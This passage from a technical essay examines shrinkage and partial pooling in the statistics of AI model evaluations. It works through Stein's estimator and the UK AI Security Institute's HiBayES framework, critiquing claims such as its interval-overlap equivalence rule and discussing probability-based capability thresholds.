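Partial pooling reduces the average squared error by 64% compared with separate averages. Even complete pooling does better than separate averages here, because noise in the separate averages causes more error than ignoring the real differences between domains.

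The gain shrinks as the number of tasks per domain grows. With 20 tasks per domain, w is 0.69, the estimate for cryptography is 71%, and the average squared error falls by 31%. With 100 tasks per domain, the estimate is 78% and the error falls by only 8%. If domains differ in size, each has its own v and therefore its own w, so the estimates for small domains move furthest.

The formula is exact when both the true rates and the errors are normally distributed. The mixed-effects models described earlier work in logits, where the calculation is more complicated, but the estimates move in the same way. HiBayES's plots show this movement, called shrinkage.

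### Shrinkage without knowing the spread

In practice nobody knows t or the true overall mean. In 1956, the American statistician Charles Stein proved that shrinkage can reduce the total error anyway. The version that he and Willard James published in 1961 applies to k independent averages X₁ to X_k, each normal with a variance of 1:

estimate_i = m_i + (1 − (k − 2)/S) × (X_i − m_i), where S = Σ(X_i − m_i)²

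Here m_i is any guess made in advance, and (k − 2)/S takes the place of 1 − w. If the results are widely scattered, S is large and the estimates hardly move. With three or more groups, the expected total squared error is lower than for separate averages, whatever the true values are. If the analyst shrinks towards the average of the results instead of a fixed guess, k − 2 becomes k − 3, and at least four groups are needed.

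Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, tried this on 18 baseball players, using each player's hit rate over his first 45 attempts of the 1970 season to predict his rate for the rest of it. The formula gave a weight of only 0.21 to a player's own record. The total squared error, on a scale that equalized the variances, fell from 17.56 to 5.01, and the estimates improved for 15 of the 18 players. One exception was Roberto Clemente, a famously good hitter, who hit 40.0% in his first 45 attempts and 34.6% afterward. His shrunken estimate was 29.0%, which was slightly less accurate than his early average.

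The number of groups, k, matters because the amount of shrinkage has to be estimated from the data. If the true rates are normally distributed, the formula reduces the average squared error by a fraction (1 − w)(k − 3)/k. For the cybersecurity example, that is 16% with four domains, 32% with six, 45% with ten and 55% with twenty, compared with 64% if t and the mean were known. Simulations in *Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments* (2019) were more encouraging. Gains began at three groups and were close to their full size by about ten. Shrinkage improved the estimates for between 85% and 90% of the groups and made the rest worse.

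Stein's result holds even when the groups are unrelated. Vassend, Sober and Fitelson, in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, discuss a well-known example that adds the share of foreign cars in Chicago to the list of baseball players. Shrinking all 19 numbers towards their common average still lowers the expected total error. But the estimate for cars then depends on an arbitrary choice between recording the foreign share and the domestic share. If 40% of the sampled cars are foreign, that figure moves down towards the players' 27%. The 60% domestic share would also move down, so the two estimates would add up to less than 100%. The same thing could happen in a safety test that recorded refusals in some domains and harmful answers in others.

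The theorem therefore supports pooling less strongly than it first appears to. It guarantees some reduction in total error, but the reduction may be tiny if the true values are far apart, and it doesn't guarantee a smaller error for any particular group.

### Which groups get a worse estimate

A group loses from shrinkage if its true rate is far enough from the mean. Its expected squared error is (1 − w)²d² + w²v with partial pooling and v with its own average. The first is larger when

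d > t × √((1 + w)/w)

In the example, this distance is 0.15 × √(1.36/0.36), or about 29 percentage points. If the true rates are normally distributed, about 5% of domains are at least that far from the mean.

Suppose the AI model would succeed on 90% of tasks in a domain that tests a dangerous skill, compared with 50% of tasks overall. The partially pooled estimate for that domain would be 64% on average, with a typical error of about 26 points. The domain's own average would have a typical error of at most 13 points, because success rates near 100% leave less room for variation between tasks. Partial pooling therefore at least doubles the typical error for the domain that evaluators most need to know about.

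A perfect score on the five tasks gives an estimate of only 68%. If a company had promised extra safeguards once the estimated success rate in any domain passed 70%, no result in this test could trigger them.

The posterior distribution is more informative than the estimate alone. After a perfect score, its standard deviation is 12 points, and it gives a 43% probability that the true rate is above 70%. A rule that required safeguards when this probability reached, say, 20% would require them here. But the 95% credible interval can mislead. If the true rate is 90%, the interval includes it only when the AI model passes practically everything in the domain. If each task is all-or-nothing, this happens 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time, so the interval misses the true rate in 41% of tests. Its coverage is about 95% only when averaged over all domains.

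### The argument for partial pooling

The case for reporting partially pooled estimates has three premises:

1. The groups are exchangeable.
2. The data, or the prior, give a good enough value for the spread between groups.
3. The aim is to minimize the total error over all groups.

If all of these conditions hold, partial pooling is the right choice, and the calculation above gives the size of the benefit. But each condition can fail in an AI evaluation.

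### When groups are not exchangeable

Exchangeability is an assumption about what the analyst knows in advance, so exchangeable groups can still turn out to be very different. But many AI tests clearly violate this assumption. AISI's comparison of open-weight models included a few expert-level tasks, and anyone would expect a model to do worse on those than on beginners' tasks. Shrinking the expert group towards the overall mean would usually make the model look better at expert tasks than it is.

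The usual remedy is to shrink each group towards a prediction of its own:

estimate = w × group mean + (1 − w) × predicted mean

The prediction could come from a regression on the tasks' difficulty level or on how long they take a human. If long tasks have a predicted success rate of 20%, the estimate for a group of long tasks that scored 40% moves down towards 20% instead of up towards 50%. The spread t is now measured around the predictions, and only the deviations from them need to be exchangeable.

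Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, tested this method on the accuracy of four small language models by topic. They drew small samples from large question sets 1,000 times and treated accuracy on the full sets as the truth. The sets had from 40 to more than 200 groups each. On multiple-choice questions, the average squared error was about 30% lower than with separate averages and 20% lower than with the regression's predictions alone. The typical reduction was 19% when every group had ten questions and 14% when every group had 50. The confidence intervals were about 20% narrower, and most had coverage of at least 90%.

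On one set of BIG-bench tasks that required exact answers, borrowing raised the squared error from 0.0010 to 0.0016. The groups were typically large, so their own averages were already accurate, and the regression predicted them badly. Fogliato and colleagues also found that the most useful predictors were which AI model was answering and how confident it was, while information about the text of the questions made little difference.

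Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *HSPR*, used past results to form the groups. Their aim was to estimate a software agent's score on four versions of SWE-bench after running only 10% of the tasks. Two tasks belonged to the same group if exactly the same earlier agents had passed them. The statistical model first predicted each group's success rate from the new agent's general ability, then let the rate vary around this prediction:

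q_g ~ Beta(c × p_g, c × (1 − p_g))

Here p_g is the predicted rate for group g, q_g is the new agent's true rate, and c determines how close the two are likely to be. Each observed result then changes the estimate for the other tasks in its group.

Including this group-level variation reduced the average error across the four benchmarks from 1.81 to 1.66 percentage points, but the interval for the difference ran from −0.01 to 0.30, so the improvement could be chance. Most of it came from the largest benchmark, where 2,294 tasks formed about 276 groups and the error fell from 1.33 to 0.72 points. The gain was negligible on SWE-bench Verified, where the average group had only 1.2 tasks and there was almost nothing to pool, and the error rose slightly on the other two benchmarks.

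Choosing the tasks well mattered more. The full method picked each new task by how much it was likely to reduce uncertainty about the final score. With the same statistical model but randomly chosen tasks, the error was 3.09 points. A simple average of a random tenth of the tasks had an error of 4.54 points, averaged over the four benchmarks, while a baseline that stratified the tasks by difficulty had 3.13. Without the task selection, the hierarchical model clearly beat the simple average but was barely better than the stratified baseline. It also needed complete results from at least ten earlier agents, which evaluators don't have for a new test.

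### Clusters of similar prompts

Sometimes there are no past results or useful labels, but some prompts are obviously variations on each other. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026; first posted October 2025) look for such groups automatically. They convert each prompt into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, then use a standard algorithm to merge the most similar prompts into clusters.

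The number of clusters is unknown, so it has a prior centered on about half the number of prompts. For each possible number, the software groups the prompts into clusters and calculates how probable the observed results would be if all prompts in a cluster had the same success rate. Groupings that make the observed results more probable get more weight. Each cluster's success rate has a uniform prior, and the overall score is the plain average of the clusters' rates.

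One test of this used four sets of 36 to 64 adversarial prompts, which try to make an AI model misbehave. Two language models with 2.8 billion parameters, small by current standards, answered each prompt 25 times. Clustering reduced the error in predicting results on held-out prompts by 4% to 73%. Treating all prompts as independent overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

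The test favored clustering because the prompts were divided so that each cluster appeared in both the training and test data. Most held-out prompts were therefore closely related to training prompts. The competing methods did not use clusters and could do little better than predict the overall average for every prompt.

Whether the method gives better overall scores is also less clear. On one set of prompts, which asked for control codes that can disrupt a computer terminal, Mamba-2.8B had an ordinary average success rate of 31%, with a 95% interval of 22% to 40%. The clustered estimate was 26%, with an interval of 24% to 28%, and it fell to 20% when people sorted the prompts into clusters by hand. These figures differ partly because the ordinary average counts every prompt equally, while the new method counts every cluster equally.

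The narrower interval is suspicious. If the test has fewer independent prompts than it seemed, we should be less certain how the AI model would handle new prompts of this kind. The interval narrowed because the method estimates the average of the clusters in the test and ignores other clusters the designers might have written. It therefore estimates something like benchmark accuracy, whereas the 22% to 40% interval was an attempt to estimate generalized accuracy.

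Llewellyn and colleagues call their statistical model hierarchical, but for any given set of clusters it uses complete pooling within each cluster and no pooling between them. Partial pooling would treat the clusters' success rates as draws from a shared distribution and estimate its spread. The paper suggests relaxing the assumption that success rates are equal within a cluster. This seems sensible, since similar-looking prompts can differ in difficulty, and question text predicted accuracy poorly in the topic study above.

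### When the spread is poorly known

The simplest estimate of t² is the variance of the observed group averages minus v. This works well with a hundred groups but badly with six. In the cybersecurity example, six domains would give an estimate of zero or less about a third of the time, even though t is 0.15. The software would then set w to zero and report the same success rate for every domain.

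Using the wrong value of t often does little harm to the average error. Suppose the true value is 0.15 and each domain has five tasks. The average squared error would still be 50% lower than with separate averages if the analyst used t = 0.05, and 47% lower with t = 0.30. No weight between 0 and 1 would do worse than separate averages here, since even complete pooling does better.

Setting t too low does more harm when the groups are larger. With 50 tasks per domain, separate averages are quite accurate, and pooled estimates using t = 0.05 would have more than twice their average squared error. Individual estimates in small groups are also sensitive to t. After a perfect score on five tasks, the estimate is 53% with t = 0.05, 68% with t = 0.15 and 84% with t = 0.30.

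Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation*, give an example from a lymphoma trial with 1,202 patients. The hazard ratio, which is below 1 if the new treatment is better, was 0.66 overall but 1.17 in the patients at lowest risk, with a wide interval of 0.63 to 2.19. Partial pooling moved this subgroup's hazard ratio to between 0.68 and 0.89. This changed the apparent result from harm to benefit, though the size of the benefit depended on the method and the prior for the spread. Choosing such a prior with few groups is a separate problem.

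A strong enough prior can decide the result almost by itself. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, compare a hierarchical model with the bootstrap on an invented test. Two AI models answer three sets of questions:

| | Set 1 (200 questions) | Set 2 (10,000) | Set 3 (20,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
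| First AI model, true accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| First AI model, correct answers | 100 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Second AI model, true accuracy | 52.5% | 50% | 50% |
| Second AI model, correct answers | 115 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

The second AI model is truly better, by an average of 0.8 percentage points over the three sets. The bootstrap's 95% interval for the first AI model's score minus the second's ran from −5.9 to 1.0 points. Longjohn and colleagues count this as the wrong conclusion because the interval included zero. The hierarchical model's interval, −2.1 to −0.3 points, correctly showed the second AI model ahead.

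However, the hierarchical model had been given most of the answer. It was a beta-binomial model, in which each AI model's accuracy on a question set has a Beta(α, β) prior. Such a prior acts like α imaginary correct answers and β imaginary wrong ones, so the weight on the real results is

w = N / (N + α + β)

where N is the number of questions. The priors were centered on 2,000 right and 2,000 wrong for the first AI model, and on 2,100 right and 1,900 wrong for the second. For the set of 200 questions, w was therefore about 0.05. The other 95% of the weight was on a prior belief that the first AI model's accuracy was 50% and the second's was 52.5%.

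An approximate calculation shows that the data contributed little. If both AI models had given the same number of correct answers on all three sets, the interval would have been about −2.0 to −0.2 points, and the second AI model would still have come out ahead. The bootstrap interval was wide because 200 questions are too few to reliably detect a difference of 2.5 points. It contained the true difference, and although it also included zero, that does not mean the two AI models are equally good. This is one constructed dataset, so it gives no evidence that hierarchical models have better coverage.

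The two methods agreed when the prior was weak and data were plentiful. The same paper applied both to the published scores of image-recognition systems on 19 tasks, each with 711 to 73,728 test images. The best system averaged 68.0% under both methods, with an interval of 67.8% to 68.1% from the bootstrap and 67.7% to 68.2% from the hierarchical model. With so many images per task, v is tiny, w is close to 1, and there is almost nothing to gain from pooling.

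### When one group matters more than the rest

Minimizing total error makes sense for a profile of an AI model's strengths and weaknesses, where mistakes in every domain are equally bad. It makes less sense for a test of dangerous capabilities, because missing one serious capability can matter more than improving a dozen other estimates. Fogliato and colleagues warn that an analyst who cares about only some of the groups should not minimize the average error over all of them.

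The choice of method tends to matter most for estimates of individual groups. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) analyzed five laboratory tasks with and without partial pooling. The two analyses gave similar average effects but different estimates for individual tasks.

Wolbers and colleagues simulated 1,000 trials, each with 1,000 patients and 25 overlapping subgroups, to measure how much shrinkage harms estimates for an exceptional group. The treatment failed completely in one subgroup but worked on average in all the others. For the subgroup where it failed, shrinkage raised the typical error in the log hazard ratio from 0.20 to between 0.22 and 0.31, and lowered coverage from 95% to between 73% and 93%.

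But shrinkage made it easier to find the exceptional subgroup, which had the worst estimate in 51% of trials without shrinkage and in 63% to 67% with it. This is probably because the subgroups varied in size. Small ones often look extreme by chance, and shrinkage moves them furthest towards the mean. The advantage disappears if all groups are equally precise, because they then have the same w and stay in the same order, as Efron and Morris pointed out. In a test with five similar tasks per domain, partial pooling can't change which domain looks most dangerous.

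Shrinkage also estimated the worst-looking subgroup more accurately. The typical error for that subgroup was 0.40 without shrinkage and 0.23 to 0.27 with it. The unshrunk error was larger because the most extreme result in a set is usually partly luck. Which estimate to use therefore depends on whether the evaluators chose the domain before or after seeing the results. If they were worried about virus design from the start, that domain's own average, with a suitable small-sample interval, is the safer figure. If they picked the highest score from 25 domains, they should expect it to be too high, and shrinkage corrects for this.

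Sometimes evaluators expect most domains to be ordinary and one or two to be exceptional, but do not know which. The domains are then still exchangeable, but a normal distribution makes extreme values too unlikely. A *heavy-tailed* distribution allows for more of them. One example is the *horseshoe* prior, which in its basic form gives each group's deviation from the mean, b_g, its own scale:

b_g ~ Normal(0, τ²λ_g²), with λ_g ~ half-Cauchy(0, 1)

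The common factor τ pulls all groups strongly towards the mean. The half-Cauchy distribution mostly produces modest values of λ_g but occasionally a very large one, which lets a group's estimate stay far from the mean if its data are clear enough.

In the simulated trials, a version of the horseshoe found the exceptional subgroup 65% of the time, compared with 62% for a normal prior in the same kind of statistical model. Its coverage for that subgroup was also better, but still only 73% to 81%. Simpler statistical models, which used normal priors and pooled only subgroups of the same type, such as age groups, had coverage of 82% to 93%. A heavy-tailed prior cannot help much when the data are too noisy to distinguish a real exception from luck. In the cybersecurity example, chance and ordinary differences between domains together give the averages a standard deviation of 25 points, so a perfect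 score is only two standard deviations above the mean.

Efron and Morris proposed a cruder protection, a limit on how far any estimate can move from the group's own average. For the 18 baseball players, ordinary shrinkage could in the worst case make the expected squared error for one player 4.6 times as large as it would be if his own average were the estimate. A limit of about 0.7 standard errors reduced that worst case to 1.5 times and kept 80% of the expected reduction in error. Clemente's estimate rose from 29.0% to 35.1%, close to his actual 34.6%. The same limit would raise the estimate for a domain with a perfect score on five tasks from 68% to about 86%, high enough to trigger the safeguards.

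## The HiBayES framework of the UK AI Security Institute

HiBayES is AISI's attempt to make partial pooling a routine part of AI testing. It consists of the May 2025 paper and a free Python package that fits the statistical models. Luettgau and colleagues argue that it gives reliable estimates even with fewer than 20 results per evaluation. They consider it unsafe to use conventional error bars or *t-tests* (tests of whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain) on so few results. They also argue that HiBayES avoids overconfident error bars and can show that two AI models are equally good, which they say a conventional test cannot do. The workflow follows good Bayesian practice, but the published examples give these claims little support.

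### From logs to intervals

The HiBayES package reads the logs of Inspect, AISI's open-source software for running evaluations. UK AISI's *The HiBayES Workflow* divides the analysis into five stages: loading, processing, modelling, checking and communicating. The analyst writes one configuration file for all five stages and runs them with a single command. Loading turns the logs into a table with one row for each attempt at a task. Processing filters the table, for example by dropping rows without a score, and keeps the original so that others can see what the analyst removed.

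In the modelling stage, the analyst chooses the equations. For one AI model with n_j results in domain j, a simple hierarchical model is

correct_j ~ Binomial(n_j, p_j)

logit(p_j) = μ + σz_j

z_j ~ Normal(0, 1)

Here μ is the average effect across domains and σ is the spread between them, and both need priors. The second and third lines together make each domain's effect a draw from Normal(μ, σ²), but writing them separately makes the model easier to fit. When σ is close to zero, all the domain effects must be nearly equal, so a search over them directly is confined to a very narrow region. Searching over the z_j instead avoids this problem because their spread does not depend on σ.

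Before looking at the results, the analyst runs a *prior predictive check*, in which the software draws values from the priors and simulates test results from them. This can expose a bad prior. Suppose the prior for μ is a wide normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 logits. About 77% of the simulated AI models would then have an average success rate below 5% or above 95%. With a standard deviation of 1, 95% of the models would have an average success rate between 12% and 88%. By default, the package plots the simulated results and waits for the analyst to approve them.

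The software then draws from the posterior using NumPyro, a Python library. Its sampler is a faster version of the random walk described earlier, and uses the slope of the posterior to propose long moves that still have a good chance of acceptance. Luettgau and colleagues run four separate chains. Each makes 2,000 warm-up draws, which tune the sampler and are discarded, and then 2,000 to 4,000 draws that are used for the result.

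Several checks show whether the chains have worked. A *divergence* is a numerical failure in one of the long moves, and usually means that the sampler cannot get into some narrow part of the posterior. *R-hat* measures whether the chains agree:

R-hat ≈ √(1 + variance of the chain means / average variance within a chain)

If all four chains have converged to the same distribution, their means are almost equal and R-hat is close to 1. Four chains that each have a standard deviation of 1, but have means of 0, 0, 0 and 1, give an R-hat of 1.12, so at least one is sampling from the wrong distribution. The *effective sample size* accounts for correlation between successive draws. If each draw has a correlation of r with the one before, N draws are equivalent to about N(1 − r)/(1 + r) independent ones. With r = 0.9, 8,000 draws are equivalent to only about 420.

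UK AISI's *Checkers* gives the package's default limits: no divergences, an R-hat below 1.01 and an effective sample size above 1,000. The paper uses a stricter minimum for effective sample size, equal to the number of draws in one chain. The example configurations allow five or ten divergences.

Passing these checks means the computer has probably sampled the posterior properly, but the equations may still describe the data poorly. A *posterior predictive check* tests for this by simulating new results from the fitted statistical model and comparing them with the real ones. It would catch the error of giving AI model A a single success rate for all six tasks.

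Finally, the package summarizes the draws in tables and plots. Luettgau and colleagues use the *highest posterior density interval*, the narrowest range that holds 95% of the posterior. With a uniform prior and one success in five runs, this interval runs from 2% to 59%, whereas cutting 2.5% of the posterior off each end gives 4% to 64%.

### Comparing statistical models with WAIC

An analyst often has several candidate sets of equations. HiBayES compares them by the *Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, or WAIC, which estimates how well each would predict new data:

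WAIC = Σ_i ln(average of P(y_i | θ) over the draws) − Σ_i (variance of ln P(y_i | θ) over the draws)

The first sum is large if the statistical model makes the observed results probable. The second is a penalty for flexibility, because a statistical model that can bend to fit these results will partly be fitting their noise. Higher values are better, which for pass-or-fail data means closer to zero. (Some other software multiplies WAIC by −2, so that lower is better.)

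Suppose first that A has the same success rate on all six tasks, with a uniform prior. The first sum is −16.4 and the penalty is 3.9, so the WAIC is −20.3. The penalty is usually close to the number of parameters, so 3.9 for a statistical model with one parameter is a sign of a bad fit.

If each task has its own success rate, equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, every count from 0 to 5 has a probability of 1/6. The first sum is 6 × ln(1/6), or −10.8, and the penalty is zero because there are no shared parameters to estimate. The WAIC is better by 9.5, with a standard error of about 2.4, calculated from the differences on the six tasks.

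WAIC ranks the candidate models but cannot show that any of them is good. The ranking also depends on what counts as one observation. Predicting another run of a familiar task is much easier than predicting a new task, and a statistical model that is better at the first can be worse at the second. *A Bayesian Hierarchical Hurdle Beta-Binomial Model for Survey-Weighted Bounded Counts* (2026), a study of American childcare providers, reports a similar limitation of leave-one-out cross-validation, a close relative of WAIC that HiBayES also computes. In that study, cross-validation scored predictions for individual providers, so it was only a rough guide to the quality of the estimates for whole states. An evaluator who wants domain scores has the same problem if WAIC scores predictions of individual tasks.

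### What the package includes

UK AISI's *Statistical Models* lists six ready-made models. Four are hierarchical models for success counts with two or three levels of grouping, and they differ mainly in their priors for the spread. The fifth is an ordinary regression for success counts, without pooling, and the sixth handles ratings on a scale, such as marks from 0 to 10. Users can add their own models in a Python file.

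Users will often need to write their own model. The hierarchical options in HiBayES handle nested groups, so none of them matches the simplest mixed-effects model for comparing two AI models, A and B, in which both share the same task effects. The list also lacks the beta-binomial model, which Luettgau and colleagues recommend for agents after it had the best WAIC in their third use case, on the agent benchmark GAIA.

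UK AISI's *Getting Started* warns that the package is still in development and users should expect bugs. Luettgau and colleagues intend the package for analysts who have already explored their data and proposed candidate models. Its main benefit for them is that someone else can rerun the entire analysis, including the checks, from the same configuration file.

### Use case 1: one AI model in two domains

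The paper's first example estimates how well Claude 3.5 Sonnet does at coding and reasoning. The coding domain combines the benchmarks MBPP and DS-1000, with 1,257 questions in all. The reasoning domain combines BoolQ and RACE-H, with 6,768 questions. The analysis uses one answer to each question.

HiBayES gave a success rate of 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning. Luettgau and colleagues plotted the 95% intervals beside conventional error bars, which were much narrower, and concluded that the conventional ones could make readers overconfident. However, the conventional bars show only one standard error either side of the average. Such bars cover the true value about 68% of the time and are about half as wide as a 95% interval. The usual formula, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives a standard error of 1.4 points for coding and 0.45 points for reasoning, and multiplying by 1.96 makes the comparison fair:

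| | One standard error either side | Ordinary 95% interval | HiBayES 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 47% | 45.6% to 48.4% | 44.2% to 49.8% | 44% to 49% |
| Reasoning, 84% | 83.6% to 84.4% | 83.1% to 84.9% | 83% to 85% |

The two methods nearly agree, as expected with this much data. Each domain has over a thousand results, so partial pooling gives almost all the weight to that domain's own average.

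Luettgau and colleagues also criticize the t-test they expect a conventional analyst to use. This paired test needs two lists of equal length, so the analyst would have to pad the coding results or discard most of the reasoning results. But coding and reasoning questions do not form pairs, and the standard test for two separate samples allows unequal sizes. It gives a difference of 37 points, with a 95% interval of 34 to 40. The interval also addresses their correct point that p-values from large samples indicate little about the size of an effect, because it gives a range for that size.

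The overall score is where the methods really differ. Averaging all 8,025 answers gives 78%, because most of the questions are about reasoning. HiBayES puts the overall score halfway between the two domains, and Luettgau and colleagues say that the plain average overestimates performance. But a simple average of the two domain scores is also halfway between them, at about 66%. They acknowledge this option but say that it would not give a reliable standard error. If the two domains are the whole target, the formula is straightforward:

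SE = ½ × √(1.41² + 0.45²) = 0.74 points

The 95% interval is then 64% to 67%. The HiBayES interval for the overall score is far wider and spans the range of both domain estimates. It seems to estimate a different quantity, how well the AI model would do in domains of this kind in general. Two domains provide very little information about that, so the width comes largely from the prior.

Equal weighting is also the analyst's choice, and HiBayES applies it here only to the domains. Within coding, every question still counts equally. The results in the second use case imply that Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered about 86% of the 257 MBPP questions correctly but only 37% of the 1,000 DS-1000 questions. Weighting the two coding benchmarks equally would raise its coding score from 47% to about 61%. Its overall score is about 78% if every question counts equally, 73% if every benchmark does and 66% if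 every domain does. No statistical method can determine which of these scores is right, because each measures something different.

### Use case 2: two AI models on four benchmarks

The second example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on the same four benchmarks. T-tests found that GPT-4o was significantly better on DS-1000 and BoolQ. HiBayES pointed to the same two differences:

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, HiBayES interval | GPT-4o, HiBayES interval | Ordinary 95% interval for the difference |
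|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 (1,000 questions) | 34% to 40% | 47% to 53% | 9 to 17 points |
| BoolQ (3,270 questions) | 75% to 78% | 80% to 83% | 3 to 7 points |

The last column uses the midpoints of the HiBayES intervals and the ordinary formula for the difference between two independent proportions. Luettgau and colleagues say that HiBayES also shows that the difference is smaller on BoolQ than on DS-1000, whereas the conventional approach can only show that both differences are significant. Ordinary confidence intervals for the differences show equally well that the BoolQ difference is smaller.

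They also point out that a t-test compares only two groups, and that running many t-tests produces false positives unless the analyst corrects for their number. With HiBayES, adding a third AI model just means adding a parameter. This is convenient, but any regression allows it, including one fitted by maximum likelihood. Hierarchical models are said to need no correction because shrinkage reduces false positives. But with thousands of questions per benchmark, shrinkage barely changes the estimates, so it gives little protection. That makes no difference in this example, since both t-test results would easily remain significant after a correction for four comparisons.

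The paper's most ambitious claim is that shrinkage lets evaluators generalize more confidently to new contexts, such as real-world use. But if real coding work differs from all four benchmarks in the same way, the pooled estimate will be biased by that difference.

### The claim about fewer than 20 results

None of the use cases tests the small-sample claim. The smallest benchmark in the first two has 257 questions. The third has 165 tasks and 11,650 results, though Luettgau and colleagues call it a low-data example because each AI model attempted each task ten times.

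The examples also use real AI models, whose true success rates nobody knows, so they cannot show whether HiBayES or a simple average is closer to the truth. The paper has no simulations with known success rates, so it gives no evidence about coverage at any sample size. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that HiBayES could reduce the amount of data that evaluations need, but the paper does not test this against known success rates either.

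The claim may still be right for some statistical models and priors, as the beta-binomial simulations by Bowyer and colleagues suggest. But HiBayES lets the user choose any equations and priors, so a good result for one combination would not show that the claim is right for the others.

### The interval-overlap rule

HiBayES includes a rule for comparing two AI models by their 95% intervals. If the intervals do not overlap, the AI models perform differently. If they overlap partly, the result is inconclusive. If the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one, the AI models perform equivalently. Luettgau and colleagues present this last criterion as a great advantage over conventional tests, in which a non-significant result does not show equivalence.

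The last part of the rule is wrong. Suppose one AI model succeeds in 500 of 1,000 independent runs and another in 5 of 10. With uniform priors, the 95% credible intervals for their success rates are 47% to 53% and 23% to 77%. The first interval lies inside the second, so under the rule the two AI models count as equivalent. But five successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate of 30% or 70%. The 95% interval for the difference between the two models' true success rates is −27 to 27 percentage points, and the probability that these rates are within five points of each other is 26%.

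The rule therefore makes equivalence easiest to establish when one AI model has hardly been tested. If the second AI model's true success rate were 70%, it would still have a 62% chance of scoring from 3 to 7 out of 10, and any of those scores would make it "equivalent" to the first. If both AI models instead had a true success rate of 50% and 1,000 runs each, their intervals would be almost equally wide, so one could contain the other only if the two scores were the same. This would happen in about 2% of comparisons, and even less often with more runs.

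Treating a lack of overlap between two 95% intervals as evidence of a difference is safe but too strict. For two independent estimates with equal standard errors, a 95% interval for the difference excludes zero when they are 2.8 standard errors apart, but their separate intervals stop overlapping only at 3.9. For example, scores of 500 and 550 out of 1,000 give intervals of 47% to 53% and 52% to 58%, which overlap slightly. Under this rule the result is inconclusive, although the probability that the second AI model is better is about 99%.

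### Equivalence with a stated margin

The alternative is to look at the difference itself. Each MCMC draw contains a value for both AI models' success rates, so the software can subtract one from the other in every draw. The resulting list of differences is a sample from the posterior of the difference. The analyst also has to state a margin m, the largest difference that is too small to matter:

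P(|p_B − p_A| < m | data) ≈ share of draws in which the difference is smaller than m

If this share is high, say above 95%, the two AI models are equivalent for the purpose at hand. Statisticians call the range from −m to m a *region of practical equivalence*. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) used a region of ±1 percentage point to compare the accuracy of two ways of combining human and AI judgments. The next table applies a margin of five points to the examples above and to a larger example.

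| Successes | Overlap rule | 95% interval for the difference | Probability that the difference is under 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 of 1,000 and 5 of 10 | Equivalent | −27 to 27 points | 26% |
| 500 and 550 of 1,000 | Inconclusive | 0.6 to 9.4 points | 50% |
| 5,000 and 5,100 of 10,000 | Inconclusive | −0.4 to 2.4 points | Over 99.9% |

In the last row, the data rule out any difference that would matter, but the overlap rule cannot show this because the two intervals are equally wide.

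The analyst must base the margin on the purpose of the test and should choose it before seeing the results. A five-point difference may be trivial in a reading test, but a rise from 1% to 6% would be alarming in a test of whether an AI model can help make a biological weapon.

Conventional statistics can also show equivalence this way, contrary to what Luettgau and colleagues say. Drug regulators have long approved generic medicines by checking that a 90% confidence interval for the ratio of two drugs' absorption lies between 80% and 125%. But subtracting draws is easier when the statistical model is complicated, and it automatically accounts for any correlation between the two estimates, which separate intervals ignore.

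### HiBayES in an international exercise

AISI has reported using HiBayES outside the paper. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes a test in which evaluators from the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two openly available models, called E and F, on the cybersecurity benchmarks Cybench and Intercode. Each model normally had ten attempts at each task. The evaluators varied the temperature, prompt, tools and token limit to find out which affect the results.

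The statistical model chosen in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) was a beta-binomial with tasks nested in benchmarks and partial pooling of the two AI models' effects. A version with an extra level for domains fitted slightly worse. The choice of benchmark made the most difference, and model E did worse at higher temperatures. (The report's list of key findings gives this result for model F, apparently by mistake.) Model E tended to do better than F overall, but their intervals overlapped a little, so the comparison would have been inconclusive under the overlap rule.

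The main result was that most of the settings had no substantial effect. For instance, the analysis found no significant effect from changing the prompt, although the raw success rates on Intercode's 79 tasks did change. F's fell from 56.5% with the standard prompt to 50.8% with a prompt that included a worked example, and E's fell from 67.5% to about 62% with either of the alternative prompts.

For these 79 tasks, F's drop of 5.7 points has a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 11 points. The interval is calculated as if the 790 runs under each prompt were independent, which if anything makes it too wide for a fixed set of tasks. This drop was the largest among several comparisons, so it is probably an overestimate. Both AI models also failed about nine in ten attempts on Cybench under every prompt, which left little room for a decline there and may have diluted the average effect.

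The data are therefore compatible with a prompt effect that many evaluators would care about. To conclude that the prompt doesn't matter, the evaluators would have needed to state a margin and show that the effect was probably smaller than that margin. Seah and colleagues list wide intervals among the exercise's limitations, and a wide interval that includes zero usually also includes important effects.

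### Probabilistic capability thresholds

AI companies' safety policies often require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of capability. Luettgau and colleagues give the example of a 25% accuracy threshold on a benchmark. A score of 75% is clearly above it, but it would make little sense to consider a model harmless at 24.9% and dangerous at 25.1%. They argue that decisions about safeguards should depend on probabilities instead of a single number.

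They are right, and the posterior makes this easy. With 1,000 independent questions and a uniform prior, a score of 24.9% gives a 48% probability that the true rate is above 25%, and a score of 25.1% gives a 54% probability. The evidence is nearly the same, as common sense suggests. In a test of 20 independent tasks, the uncertainty is much greater:

| Score | Probability that the true rate is above 25% |
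|---|---|
| 2 of 20 (10%) | 7% |
| 3 of 20 (15%) | 19% |
| 5 of 20 (25%) | 57% |
| 6 of 20 (30%) | 74% |
| 8 of 20 (40%) | 94% |
| 9 of 20 (45%) | 98% |

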